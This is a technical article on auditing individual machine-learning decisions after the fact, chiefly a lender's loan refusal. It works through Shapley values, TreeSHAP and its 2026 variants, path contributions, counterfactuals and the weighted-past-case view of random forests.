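# Auditing machine-learning decisions after the fact: random forests, neural networks and unsupervised models

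## What auditing a single automated decision involves

Machine learning fits a mathematical model to past cases so that it can process new ones. Banks use such models to assess loan applications, insurers to flag claims, and hospitals to sort patients by urgency. A post-hoc audit examines a decision already made with such a model. The auditor may work from the trained model, the records of the case, or the model's outputs for new inputs.

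Researchers define "auditing" differently. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, includes both tests before a system's release and later evaluations of its actual behaviour, which a specific event can prompt. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, reserve the term for scrutiny before release and call the later work forensics, since its findings have to survive a challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute. The narrowest form of this later work examines why a single decision was made, such as a lender's refusal of a loan.

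The model receives the applicant's file as features, which are inputs such as income, the amount requested or the number of missed payments. It returns a score, say an estimated 31% chance of default. The lender has set a threshold of 25%, so it refuses the application. This refusal is the decision, and it depends on both the score and the threshold. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) point out in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that refusing credit is different from predicting default. A lender may accept a risky applicant at a high interest rate, or rank applicants by expected profit, which requires figures other than the default score. Even a perfect explanation of that score would then only partly explain a refusal.

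### How different models turn an input into an output

A model family is a class of models with the same structure. The simplest is the linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. For yes-or-no outcomes, its usual form is logistic regression, which converts the sum into a probability.

A decision tree is a series of if-then tests. A tree for loan applications might test whether income is below £30,000 and, if so, whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past year. Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, an end point that stores a number, such as the share of past borrowers in that leaf who defaulted.

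A random forest combines many trees, commonly a few hundred. The trees differ because the training program draws a fresh sample of the past cases for each one and considers only a random subset of the features at each split. It samples with replacement, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. The forest then combines the trees' results by soft voting, which averages their scores, or hard voting, which counts how many trees vote for refusal. These methods can lead to different decisions. If three trees give default scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 and the cut-off is 0.5, soft voting gives an average of 0.57 and the lender refuses, whereas hard voting leads to approval because two of the three scores are below the cut-off.

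Boosted trees are also an ensemble, but the program grows them in sequence and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. It adds up the trees' outputs to get the score, whereas a random forest averages its trees' outputs or counts their votes.

A neural network passes the features through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a non-linear function to it and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces the score. Each unit's output, even in the first layer, usually depends on many features.

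Lenders normally build all of these by supervised training, which adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels on past cases, such as "repaid" or "defaulted". Unsupervised training uses cases without labels. A clustering method such as k-means places a chosen number of centre points among the past cases and assigns a new applicant to the nearest one. It outputs a group number, and a person has to decide what the group means. An anomaly detector scores how unusual a case is. Like supervised models, anomaly detectors can be built from trees or neural networks. The isolation forest, a common type, uses trees that split the data at random until each case stands alone, and cases that need few splits get high scores. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its input, so a large error marks an unusual case.

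### Five questions behind one "why"

Someone who asks why a lender refused a loan may want to know how much each feature changed the score, which features were enough to determine the decision, what change would have reversed it, which past cases influenced it, or whether it was correct.

An attribution addresses the score. It gives each feature a number that states its share. For a linear model the shares are easy to read off, but elsewhere features interact, and the effect of learning the applicant's income may depend on whether one already knows the debts. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game, deals with this by averaging a feature's added effect over all orders in which the features can be revealed:

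$$\phi_i(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v_x(S\cup\{i\})-v_x(S)\bigr]$$

$\phi_i(x)$ is the share of feature $i$ in the score of applicant $x$. $F$ is the set of all features, and $|F|$ is their number. $S$ is any group of features that leaves out $i$, and $v_x(S)$ is the value of that group, such as the expected score when only those features of the applicant are known. The term in square brackets is the change in value when $i$ joins the group. The fraction weights this change by the proportion of all $|F|!$ possible feature orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The shares sum to the difference between the applicant's score and the value with no features known. That value depends on the baseline, which is the reference input or population used for comparison. SHAP is the group of methods that compute or estimate these shares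 for model outputs, and TreeSHAP is its exact version for trees.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes Shapley values as the only additive attributions that meet three conditions: the shares sum correctly, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature whose added effect grows does not lose share. But this uniqueness holds only after someone has chosen $v$, and the survey stresses that the choice changes the results substantially. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes the same point about credit refusals. Its method compares a refused applicant with reference applicants who passed and divides the difference in score among blocks of features. The shares add up exactly, so they account for the difference, but this does not show that the reference applicants were the right people to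 compare with. A large share for the block "revolving credit" also does not show whether the trouble was a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit.

A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of feature values that fixes the decision whatever the other features are. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) writes the condition as $f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x)$ for every $z$. This means that if we keep the applicant's own values on the set $S$ and fill in all other features from any possible input $z$, the decision $f$ stays the same. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) also requires that no smaller part of the set be enough. Its example is a college that admits anyone who passed the entrance exam and who also has applied before, has high grades or has work experience. Greg was admitted because he passed, has applied before and has work experience, though his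 grades are not high. His admission has two sufficient reasons: the exam with the earlier application, and the exam with the work experience. Susan, a first-time applicant with high grades and no work experience, was also admitted, but her only sufficient reason is the exam with the grades.

Greg's case also shows why finding a sufficient reason for a decision does not establish what would reverse it. His work experience belongs to one of his sufficient reasons, but the college would have admitted him without it because he had applied before. Failing the exam is the only single change that would have kept him out, since only the exam appears in both reasons. Given that he passed, the college would have rejected him only if he had neither applied before nor worked.

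A counterfactual is a changed input that would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes it as the "closest possible world" with a better outcome, and suggests that several diverse counterfactuals may help a person more than the single closest one. Fernández-Loría and colleagues list three for one refused borrower. Changing only the loan amount, only the income or only the credit scores to average would have reversed the refusal. In the attribution for the same borrower, the loan amount raises the estimated chance of default by roughly 2.5%, but that figure does not show that a smaller loan would have been enough to reverse the refusal.

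A feature can even have the largest Shapley value and no effect on the decision. The same researchers construct a system with three features in which either of the first two is enough to clear the threshold. The third adds a great deal to the score, but only when one of the others is present and the score has already cleared the threshold. Computing Shapley values for the decision instead of the score fixes this case, since the third feature then gets zero. But the researchers also compare two decision rules that still get identical values when computed this way, although one requires a person to change two features together to reverse the outcome and the other requires changing only one of them.

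Constructed examples prove that such gaps can exist but give little evidence of how often they occur. Mothilal, Mahajan, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, studied three public datasets on income and credit using SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around a single case. On the German credit data, a search that could alter only one of the three top-ranked features found the reversals it sought less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time. A search over the features outside the top three almost always succeeded, though the comparison is a little unfair because the dataset has twenty features and the second search could change many more of them. In another dataset, where a loan grade assigned by the lending company dominates, altering the top feature produced reversals much more often. Still,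 a high rank in an attribution was poor evidence that the feature could have changed the outcome. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) also reports mismatches between Shapley values and sufficient reasons. Features irrelevant to a decision can have non-zero Shapley values, and relevant ones can have a value of zero.

For a random forest that averages its trees, an auditor can trace a score to the past cases that contributed to it. *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions* (Boström, 2023) uses the fact that the score exactly equals a weighted sum of the training labels. In each tree, the new applicant lands in a leaf with some of the training cases, and each of those cases gets a share of the leaf. A case's weight is its average share over all the trees. The list of contributing cases is complete, but it can be very long. In a yes-or-no task on chemical compounds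 with about 3,800 training cases, an average prediction drew on some 566 of them in a forest of 100 trees and about 2,050 in a forest of 1,500 trees.

That identity treats the trees as fixed. The other reading, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) adopts, is how the output would change if one training case were absent. Removing a case can change the trees' splits, so its weight in the sum may not match the effect of removing it. Retraining once per case usually takes too much computation, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions, which combine the slopes of the model's error on the case in question and on the training case with the curvature of the average training error. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that the formula assumes a model at a true minimum of its training error, which neural networks usually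 don't reach. They tested the estimates on small language models by retraining without all the sentences that carried a given fact or grammatical pattern, then checking whether influence scores picked out those sentences. On average the high-scoring examples were relevant, though they did not always contain the fact or pattern itself. Because the tests used language models, they provide indirect evidence about neural networks used for loan decisions.

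### Faithful to the model, true of the world

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes. Every question so far, except whether the refusal was correct, is about the model, and a faithful answer to any of these may describe a bad model. Fernández-Loría and colleagues state that their counterfactuals identify what caused the system's output and do not necessarily reveal anything about causes outside it. Even if a higher income figure on the form would have reversed the refusal, a pay rise would not necessarily make this applicant more likely to repay.

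A pay rise may not secure the loan. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, show that advice to change a feature assumes that the change clearly corresponds to a real-world action and that the model stays the same over time. A new job, for example, may raise income but also shorten the recorded length of employment.

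It is harder to check whether the refusal was correct, because nobody observes how the applicant would have handled the loan. Without needing an attribution, an auditor can verify that the recorded income was accurate and that the threshold matched the lender's policy, and can look at how accepted applicants with similar scores fared. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators not to rule out that a model worked exactly as built and still produced a harmful result.

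### What the auditor can reach

An auditor with the full model can read its parameters, follow the applicant's file through every step and run it again. An auditor who can only query the model can submit new inputs and see the outputs. This is enough to confirm any proposed counterfactual by trying it, but confirming a sufficient reason would require trying every combination of the other features. An auditor with only past outputs can search a log of earlier cases for near-identical applicants with a different outcome, but cannot test new cases.

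Researchers mostly describe access as white-box, grey-box or black-box, but they define grey-box access differently. In *Access Denied* (2025), a grey-box auditor sees some of a model's inner workings, while for Dehghantanha and Homayoun, a grey-box investigator has logs and configuration but none of the model's internals. Both *Access Denied* and Diakopoulos add "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the context around the model, such as its documentation or training data.

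An auditor querying a model can need fewer samples if it returns scores rather than just yes-or-no decisions. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) measured how many samples an auditor needs to test for a gap in approval rates between groups. For one model, the average fell from 2,349 with decisions alone to 708 with logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities. However, an audit of scores is only a proxy for an audit of decisions.

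How much an auditor gains from more access to a model depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the information each received. Extra queries and computing power helped more than internal access in estimating a gap between groups. Internal access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had substituted the model's response to a different input for its response to the query. This second task is much closer to auditing a single refusal, which depends on whether the output on file belongs to the applicant in question.

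### The records an audit needs

A provider may update or retire a model between the decision and the complaint. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for model-version attestation, a verifiable and time-stamped link between an observed output and the exact version and settings that produced it. Without one, an outside investigator has to assume that the model under examination is the one that refused the loan. For a loan model, the file should hold at least:

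- the model version, the threshold, and any rule that the lender applied after the score;
- the inputs exactly as they entered the model, after cleaning, filling of gaps and grouping, together with the original application, so that an auditor can catch errors between the two;
- the software settings and any random seed that a rerun depends on;
- the baseline population, if anyone is to compute or check attributions;
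- the training data and, for a forest, a note of which cases each tree drew, since Boström's weights depend on it.

The way an analyst represents an input can change the importance SHAP assigns to it. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives a hypothetical case in which a model refuses Ann, who is 30, a loan. For the same model, SHAP assigns her age high importance when the analyst uses the raw number, and lower importance when the analyst first groups ages into bands.

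Some of this record-keeping is already officially expected. The checklist in *Task 3*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), includes a record of each model update and its effect on outputs. The EU's AI Act, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun summarise it, requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and their providers to keep the logs.

### The claim about forests and neural networks

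The ICO classes random forests as "black box" models, along with neural networks, support vector machines and other ensembles, but lists single decision trees among eleven "broadly interpretable" techniques. Its *Annexe 2* cites the number of trees in a forest and the hundreds or thousands of nodes that one tree may have. Boström also describes forests as widely considered black boxes. A person can read each tree, but can hardly follow several hundred paths that often give conflicting predictions. People who work with these models, however, often say that an auditor can reconstruct a random forest's decision after the fact, because a forest consists of explicit rules, and cannot do the same for a neural network or a model trained without labels.

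The two positions address somewhat different questions, since one is about what an auditor can compute from a forest and the other is about what a person can understand. In its testable form, the claim is that an auditor who has the full model and its records can give faithful answers about a forest's scores and decisions, and that no procedure gives comparable answers for a neural network, a clustering or an anomaly detector.

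## Exact breakdowns of a random forest's score

A random forest with soft voting computes its score by averaging its trees' outputs, so an auditor who has the trees can divide the score among the applicant's features or among the past cases used in training. Either way the parts add up exactly to the score, but the division among features depends on choices that the forest does not determine.

### Following the applicant down each tree

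Each test in a tree splits a group of training cases in two. The software can record the average outcome of each group, and an auditor with the training data can recompute these averages.

Suppose that 30% of the past borrowers used to train a tree defaulted. The tree first splits them by whether they had arrears, meaning overdue payments. Half of them did, and 50% of that half defaulted, compared with 10% of the others. The tree then splits only the borrowers with arrears, dividing them by income into two equal halves. The default rate was 80% among the low earners and 20% among the high earners. A new applicant with arrears and a low income therefore gets a score of 0.80.

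Along this applicant's path, the average rises from 0.30 to 0.50 at the test for arrears and from 0.50 to 0.80 at the test for income. The path method credits each change to the feature tested at that point, so arrears get 0.20 and income gets 0.30. With the starting value of 0.30, they add up to 0.80. For a forest, the auditor does this in every tree and averages the results:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t(\text{root})+\sum_{i\in F} c_i(x),\qquad c_i(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\sum_{(p\to q)\in P_t(x,i)}\bigl[m_t(q)-m_t(p)\bigr]$$

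Here $T$ is the number of trees and $m_t(p)$ is the average training outcome at point $p$ of tree $t$. $P_t(x,i)$ is the set of steps on the applicant's path at which tree $t$ tests feature $i$, and $c_i(x)$ is that feature's contribution. The equation is exact because every average between the root and the leaf is added once and subtracted once, so only the leaf's value and the root's value remain.

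Kuz'min and colleagues devised the method for forests that predict quantities. *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (Palczewska, Palczewski and colleagues, 2013) extended it to forests that sort cases into classes. Ando Saabas later released a Python version called treeinterpreter. Its entry on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, gives the same equation, in which the prediction is the "bias" plus one contribution per feature. Bias here means the starting value, not unfairness.

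The starting value differs slightly from the average outcome in the training data, because each tree's random sample of the cases has a slightly different average. In *Forest Floor Visualizations of Random Forests*, Welling, Refsgaard and colleagues (2016) add a term for this sampling step, so that the breakdown can start from the overall training average and still be exact. They also compute contributions for boosted trees. The method does not directly fit rotation forests, a variant in which one test can combine several features, because it would be unclear which feature to credit.

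A feature can have a contribution of zero even though it changed the scores of individual trees. Palczewska and colleagues illustrate their method with ten iris flowers and a forest of two trees. For one flower, the trees disagree about the species and all four features get a contribution of zero, although petal length raised one tree's score and lowered the other's by the same amount. An auditor who sees only the forest's averages would wrongly conclude that petal length did nothing, so it helps to look at the contributions tree by tree.

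### The same total divided differently

The path method uses only the order of the tests, whereas the Shapley value averages over all orders. To get Shapley values for the loan tree, the auditor also needs the expected score of someone known only to have a low income. If income and arrears are independent, half of the low earners have arrears, and the expected score is half of 0.80 plus half of 0.10, or 0.45. The shares are then:

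$$\phi_{\text{arrears}}=\tfrac12(0.50-0.30)+\tfrac12(0.80-0.45)=0.275$$

$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac12(0.45-0.30)+\tfrac12(0.80-0.50)=0.225$$

The Shapley values also sum to 0.50, but arrears now rank above income. Learning only of the arrears raises the expected score by 0.20, and learning only of the low income raises it by 0.15. Learning both raises it by 0.50, so the remaining 0.15 comes from the combination. The path method assigns all of that 0.15 to income, because the tree tests income last, while the Shapley value assigns half to each feature. Both calculations are correct, because the model and its starting value determine only the total, and how to divide it is a convention.

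The ranking can matter legally, because US lenders must tell refused applicants the main factors behind the refusal (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023, *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*). For this applicant, the choice of convention would determine whether the lender's letter lists income or arrears first.

However, a good argument against the path method is that it can lower a feature's contribution when the model relies on that feature more. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes a model that gives a patient 80 points for having both fever and cough, and otherwise none. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average score is 20. If the tree tests fever first, the path method gives a patient with both symptoms 20 points for fever and 40 for cough. A second model adds 10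 points whenever the patient has a cough. Cough now matters more, so the tree tests it first, and its path contribution for the same patient falls from 40 to 25, while its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

They call this failure inconsistency, meaning that a feature's share can go down when the model depends on it more. They also showed the original fever-and-cough tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point increase. Most often, people split it equally, as Shapley values do. A smaller number gave more to fever, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the path method does. This is weak support for Shapley values in general, since the two symptoms play identical roles in that tree, which makes an equal split the obvious answer.

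The problem with the path method is smaller in a large forest, because each split considers only a random subset of features and so the trees test them in different orders. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) prove in *Explainable AI for Trees* that for yes-or-no features, path contributions equal Shapley values in an infinite forest of fully grown trees with random splits. Real forests are finite and their splits are fitted to the data, so features that the trees usually test early still tend to get too little credit.

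### How TreeSHAP avoids listing every group of features

With two features, an auditor has to consider only four groups of known features, but with twenty there are more than a million. The direct method goes through the groups one at a time. When a tree tests a feature in the group, the method follows the applicant's branch. Otherwise, it follows both branches and weights their results by the share of training cases that went each way. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each, and $M$ features, the running time grows as $TLM2^M$.

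TreeSHAP gets the same numbers by going through each tree once. Lundberg and colleagues describe a procedure that amounts to this:

1. On the way down to a leaf, the algorithm lists the features tested so far. For each one it stores the share of training cases that took this branch, which counts when the feature is unknown. It also stores a 1 if the applicant takes the branch and a 0 if not, which counts when the feature is known.
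2. It keeps a running tally of how much of the Shapley weighting reaches the branch, with a separate entry for each possible number of known features. The entries have to be separate because the weight of a group depends on its size.
3. At the leaf, it takes each listed feature out of the tally in turn. It multiplies what remains by the leaf's value and by the difference between the feature's two stored numbers, and adds the result to the feature's share.
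4. It sums these amounts over all leaves and combines the trees.

If a path tests the same feature twice, the algorithm merges the two tests into one entry.

The loan tree has three leaves. The leaf for arrears and low income adds $0.80\times(1-0.5)\times0.75=0.30$ to the share of arrears. The factor 0.75 is the average of 1, when the income is known, and 0.5, when it is unknown. The leaf for arrears and high income adds $0.20\times(1-0.5)\times0.25=0.025$, since this applicant can reach it only while the income is unknown. The leaf for no arrears adds $0.10\times(0-0.5)=-0.05$. The sum is 0.275, as before.

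The running time now grows as $TLD^2$, where $D$ is the depth of the deepest tree, and is no longer exponential in the number of features. In the 2018 experiments, explaining one prediction of a boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds. The researchers checked the algorithm against the direct method on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features. Methods that only query a model have to estimate Shapley values by sampling. For a kidney disease dataset with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues calculated that precise estimates of this kind would have taken almost two days of processor time.

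The algorithm's speed depends on the forest's additive structure. The Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values, so the algorithm can handle each tree separately.

### What it means to leave a feature out

The Shapley formula needs a value for every group of known features, and a model cannot normally run with inputs missing. Someone has to decide what stands in for them. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, define the main options, where $S$ is the group of known features and $\bar S$ the rest:

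$$v^{\text{cond}}_x(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S],\qquad v^{\text{int}}_x(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})],\qquad v^{\text{base}}_x(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$$

The conditional value is the average score of people who share the applicant's known features. The interventional value keeps the applicant's known features and fills in the others from people drawn from the whole population. The baseline value takes the missing features from a single reference person $x'$. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that the conditional and interventional values agree only if the features are independent.

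Features are rarely independent in credit data. Suppose that only 10% of borrowers without arrears have low incomes. The tree and its scores stay the same, since the tree never tests the income of those borrowers. But low earners now make up 30% of the population, and five in six of them have arrears, so the conditional value of knowing only that income is low is 0.683, while the interventional value is still 0.45.

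The table shows how each treatment divides the same applicant's score of 0.80. The reference person for the baseline has no arrears and a high income.

| Treatment of a left-out feature | Starting value | Arrears | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.30 | 0.158 | 0.342 |
| Interventional | 0.30 | 0.215 | 0.285 |
| Baseline | 0.10 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree tests arrears first | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.225 |
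| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree tests income first | 0.30 | 0.098 | 0.402 |

The last two rows refer to the original version of TreeSHAP, described above, which researchers call path-dependent. Despite the similar name, it is a Shapley method, not the path method. When a feature is left out, this version uses the shares of training cases stored in the tree, and those shares depend on the tests higher up.

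The original loan tree tests arrears first, then income. When the arrears are known and the income is not, the algorithm uses the income split among borrowers with arrears, which gives the conditional value. When the income is known and the arrears are not, it uses the share of all borrowers who have arrears. This ignores that low earners have arrears more often, so the result is the interventional value. A second tree could test income first, then arrears, and give every possible applicant the same score. In that tree, the algorithm gets the conditional value when only the income is known and the interventional value when only the arrears are known. The share of the score credited to arrears then falls from 0.275 to 0.098.

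Filom and colleagues prove that path-dependent TreeSHAP has this defect and show that it can affect realistic training. They construct two trees that compute the same function but test different features first. The two first tests score almost equally on the standard measures for choosing a split, so a training program could easily produce either tree. For 27% of the cases, the output is about 0.74 below average. Calculated from the paper's figures, the path-dependent values in one tree are −0.49 for one feature and −0.25 for the other, while in the second tree the same features get −0.29 and −0.45. Interventional values are the same for both trees because they depend only on the function's inputs and outputs. More training data doesn't help, since the path-dependent values do not in general approach either the conditional or the interventional ones.

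An auditor who wants to know which inputs the model responded to should therefore prefer the interventional version. It also always gives zero to a feature the model never uses. The conditional version can give a share of the score to a postcode the model ignores, because the postcode is correlated with arrears. That may be useful to someone studying what a postcode reveals about people's scores, but it would be a poor reason to give in a refusal letter.

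Interventional values have drawbacks too. They rely on the model's scores for invented people, such as someone with this applicant's low income and another borrower's very large mortgage, and the training data may contain nobody like that. They also require a background dataset. The running time grows as $TLR$, where $R$ is the number of background cases, but a small background makes the values imprecise. According to Filom and colleagues, the TreeSHAP documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000 cases, and the original experiments used 200. A lender and an auditor who draw different backgrounds will get somewhat different shares for the same applicant. The file should therefore record both the background cases and the version of TreeSHAP the lender ran.

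Filom and colleagues avoid the need for a small background for one type of model. CatBoost, a program for boosted trees, normally builds trees that apply the same test at every point on a level. In such trees, the shares are constant within each leaf, and a formula computes them from numbers stored in the model. The shares for every leaf can be stored in a table in advance, so explaining an applicant's score takes little more than looking up one leaf per tree.

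### The algorithms of 2026

Recent work has removed much of the computation that large sets of background cases require. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) introduced the WOODELF algorithm. For a given leaf, the calculation depends only on which tests along the path to it each person passes. WOODELF can therefore process all background cases with the same pattern of passes and failures together, whereas simpler methods compare each applicant with each background case. With $n$ applicants and $m$ background cases, the work grows with $n+m$ rather than $n\times m$, as *Woodelf++* (2026) explains.

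On a dataset with 3 million rows to explain, 5 million background cases and 127 features, WOODELF took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor. The best earlier method took 44 minutes. An auditor can therefore use a lender's entire training set as the background instead of a sample of 200. But the preparation time grows exponentially with the depth of the trees, which is a problem for random forests because their trees are often deep. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) adapts the algorithm to deep trees.

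Path-dependent TreeSHAP has also become faster. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, start from a different way of writing the Shapley value. Suppose that each of the other features is known with probability $p$. One can work out the average effect of adding feature $i$ for a given $p$, then average the result over all $p$ from 0 to 1. In the loan tree with independent features, arrears add 0.20 when the income is unknown and 0.35 when it is known. At a given $p$ the average is $0.20+0.15p$, and

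$$\int_0^1 (0.20+0.15\,p)\,dp=0.275.$$

For any tree, the expression under the integral is a polynomial in $p$, so its values at a few well-chosen points determine the integral exactly. Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight points were enough to reach the precision of the computer's arithmetic, even for very deep trees. On an ordinary processor, their program was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as the earlier one for 12 boosted models. They have merged it into XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. For single features, their calculation is equivalent to one that Li, Yu and Low (2026) derived differently in *TreeGrad-Ranker*.

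The new method also avoids a rounding problem in TreeSHAP. TreeSHAP is exact in theory, but its formulas subtract large numbers from each other, which can magnify the computer's rounding errors. Wettenstein and colleagues tested both methods on increasingly deep trees and found that TreeSHAP's shares no longer reliably added up to the score once the depth passed 32, while the new method remained accurate. An auditor examining a forest of deep trees should check that the shares sum to the score, which is easy to do. The new method still computes path-dependent values, so two trees that give identical scores can get different explanations.

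Mohammadi and colleagues use a similar integral for interventional and baseline values, and for other models built from sums of products. The user sets the largest acceptable error, and the program calculates in advance how many points it needs. On a medical survival problem with 396,065 features, an exact calculation took about five minutes per explanation. Allowing an error of one millionth cut this to 0.36 seconds. The guarantee does not cover rounding error or the error from using a finite background in place of the whole population.

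### Separating interactions

A single number per feature cannot show how much of the score comes from a combination of features. In the loan tree with independent features, 0.15 of the 0.50 came from having both arrears and a low income. Lundberg, Erion and Lee extend Shapley values to pairs. Their method splits the 0.50 into main effects of 0.20 for arrears and 0.15 for income, plus 0.15 for the pair, which it records as 0.075 for each feature. This is more informative for a refused applicant than the two totals, because it shows that the low income added twice as much to the score because of the arrears as it would have on average.

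Welling and colleagues use plots to look for interactions between features. The traditional tool is the partial dependence plot, which shows the forest's average score as one feature changes and the others keep their values from the data. For the loan tree, it shows 0.45 at low income and 0.15 at high income, but it doesn't show that income matters only for borrowers with arrears. A forest floor plot instead shows the path contribution of income for each training case as a separate point. At low income, the points lie at 0.30 for borrowers with arrears and at 0 for the rest. Two people with the same income get different contributions, so some other feature must be involved, and colouring the points by arrears reveals which one. However, the plots use path contributions, so they also depend on the order of the tests.

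The Hoeffding decomposition writes the whole model as a sum of functions: a constant, one function for each feature, one for each pair, and so on. Each function must average to zero given the values of any smaller group of its features. Only one decomposition meets this requirement, and in it a pair's function contains only what the two features cannot account for separately. When the features are independent, the functions can be computed from simple averages, and for the loan applicant their values are again 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15.

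No such formula exists when features are dependent. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) estimates the parts from a sample of data. The algorithm cuts each feature's range at every threshold the tree uses for it, which divides the space of possible inputs into a grid of boxes. Every function in the decomposition is constant on each box, so finding the functions is a least-squares problem, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of cases. In the population where low earners usually have arrears, the loan applicant's parts are about 0.11 for arrears, 0.31 for income and 0.08 for the pair. The part for arrears is smaller than before because a low income already makes them likely.

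Bénard proves that the estimates converge to the true decomposition of the trees as the sample grows. Across an ensemble, main effects and interactions are separated only approximately, because each tree has its own grid. In experiments, the functions implied by TreeSHAP were close to Bénard's but noisier, and they sometimes mixed main effects with interactions. This similarity gives path-dependent TreeSHAP some of the theoretical support it lacked, although the evidence for the link is empirical.

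### The breakdown by past cases

A forest's score is also an exact weighted average of past outcomes, the identity Boström uses to list the cases behind a prediction. It goes back to Lin and Jeon (2006), in *Random forests and adaptive nearest neighbors*, who studied forests that predict quantities. In symbols,

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j(x)\,y_j,\qquad w_j(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{b_{tj}\,\mathbf{1}[\,x_j\in \ell_t(x)\,]}{N_t(x)}$$

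where $y_j$ is the outcome of past case $j$, and $b_{tj}$ is the number of times that tree $t$ drew this case for its sample. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the case falls in the applicant's leaf $\ell_t(x)$ and 0 otherwise, and $N_t(x)$ is the number of draws in that leaf. The weights are never negative and sum to 1.

Suppose the loan tree was trained on 400 borrowers. The applicant's leaf contains 100 of them, each with a weight of 0.01, and the 80 who defaulted produce the score of 0.80. If the forest has a second tree in which the applicant's leaf contains 20 borrowers, each of those has a weight of 0.05 in that tree. A borrower in both leaves has an overall weight of 0.03, the average of the borrower's weights in the two trees.

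Lin and Jeon describe this as a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts an outcome from the most similar past cases. Ordinary nearest-neighbour methods use a distance measure fixed in advance, whereas a forest adapts its measure of similarity to the data. If the trees often test arrears and rarely test age, two borrowers of very different ages can count as close neighbours, but two who differ in arrears usually cannot. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015) calls the connection to nearest-neighbour methods a critical step in an otherwise limited theory.

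According to *Random Forests for Regression as a Weighted Sum* (2024), nobody has found an explicit formula for the weights under any rule for choosing splits. This is a problem for theorists who want to predict a forest's behaviour before training, but an auditor has the finished trees and can calculate the weights by counting the cases in each leaf.

The two breakdowns are related because every average on the applicant's path is taken over past borrowers. The test for arrears removed 200 of the 400 borrowers, which raised the default rate from 0.30 to 0.50. The test for income removed another 100 and raised it to 0.80. A feature's path contribution is therefore the change in the default rate when tests on that feature narrow the set of comparable cases. An auditor can check whether that set is reasonable, for example whether the cases with the largest weights are recent and have correct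 labels.

The weights still depend on how a tree computes its scores. In the loan tree, an applicant without arrears shares a leaf with everyone else without arrears. In the equivalent tree that tests income first, the same applicant shares a leaf only with those without arrears in the same income group. Both trees give a score of 0.10, but they base it on different sets of past cases. The formula also does not apply to boosted trees, whose leaves do not store average outcomes.

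### When the trees vote

A breakdown is useful only if it breaks down the quantity that the lender compared with the threshold. Boosted trees for yes-or-no outcomes usually add up log-odds and convert the total into a probability at the end, so TreeSHAP's shares normally add up in log-odds too. Lundberg and colleagues point out that no simple adjustment turns exact shares of an output into exact shares of a non-linear transformation of it. A breakdown in log-odds still works for the decision itself, because a threshold for the probability corresponds to a threshold for the log-odds.

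A random forest's decision can disagree with its score. Palczewska and colleagues study a forest in which each tree casts one vote and the majority decides, but they calculate feature contributions from the average of the trees' outputs. They state that for the two to match, every leaf must contain training cases of only one class. Each tree then outputs 0 or 1, so the average is the share of votes for class 1. Trees grown to their full depth may meet this condition, but a lender who sets a minimum leaf size will usually break it, because some leaves will then contain both defaulters and non-defaulters.

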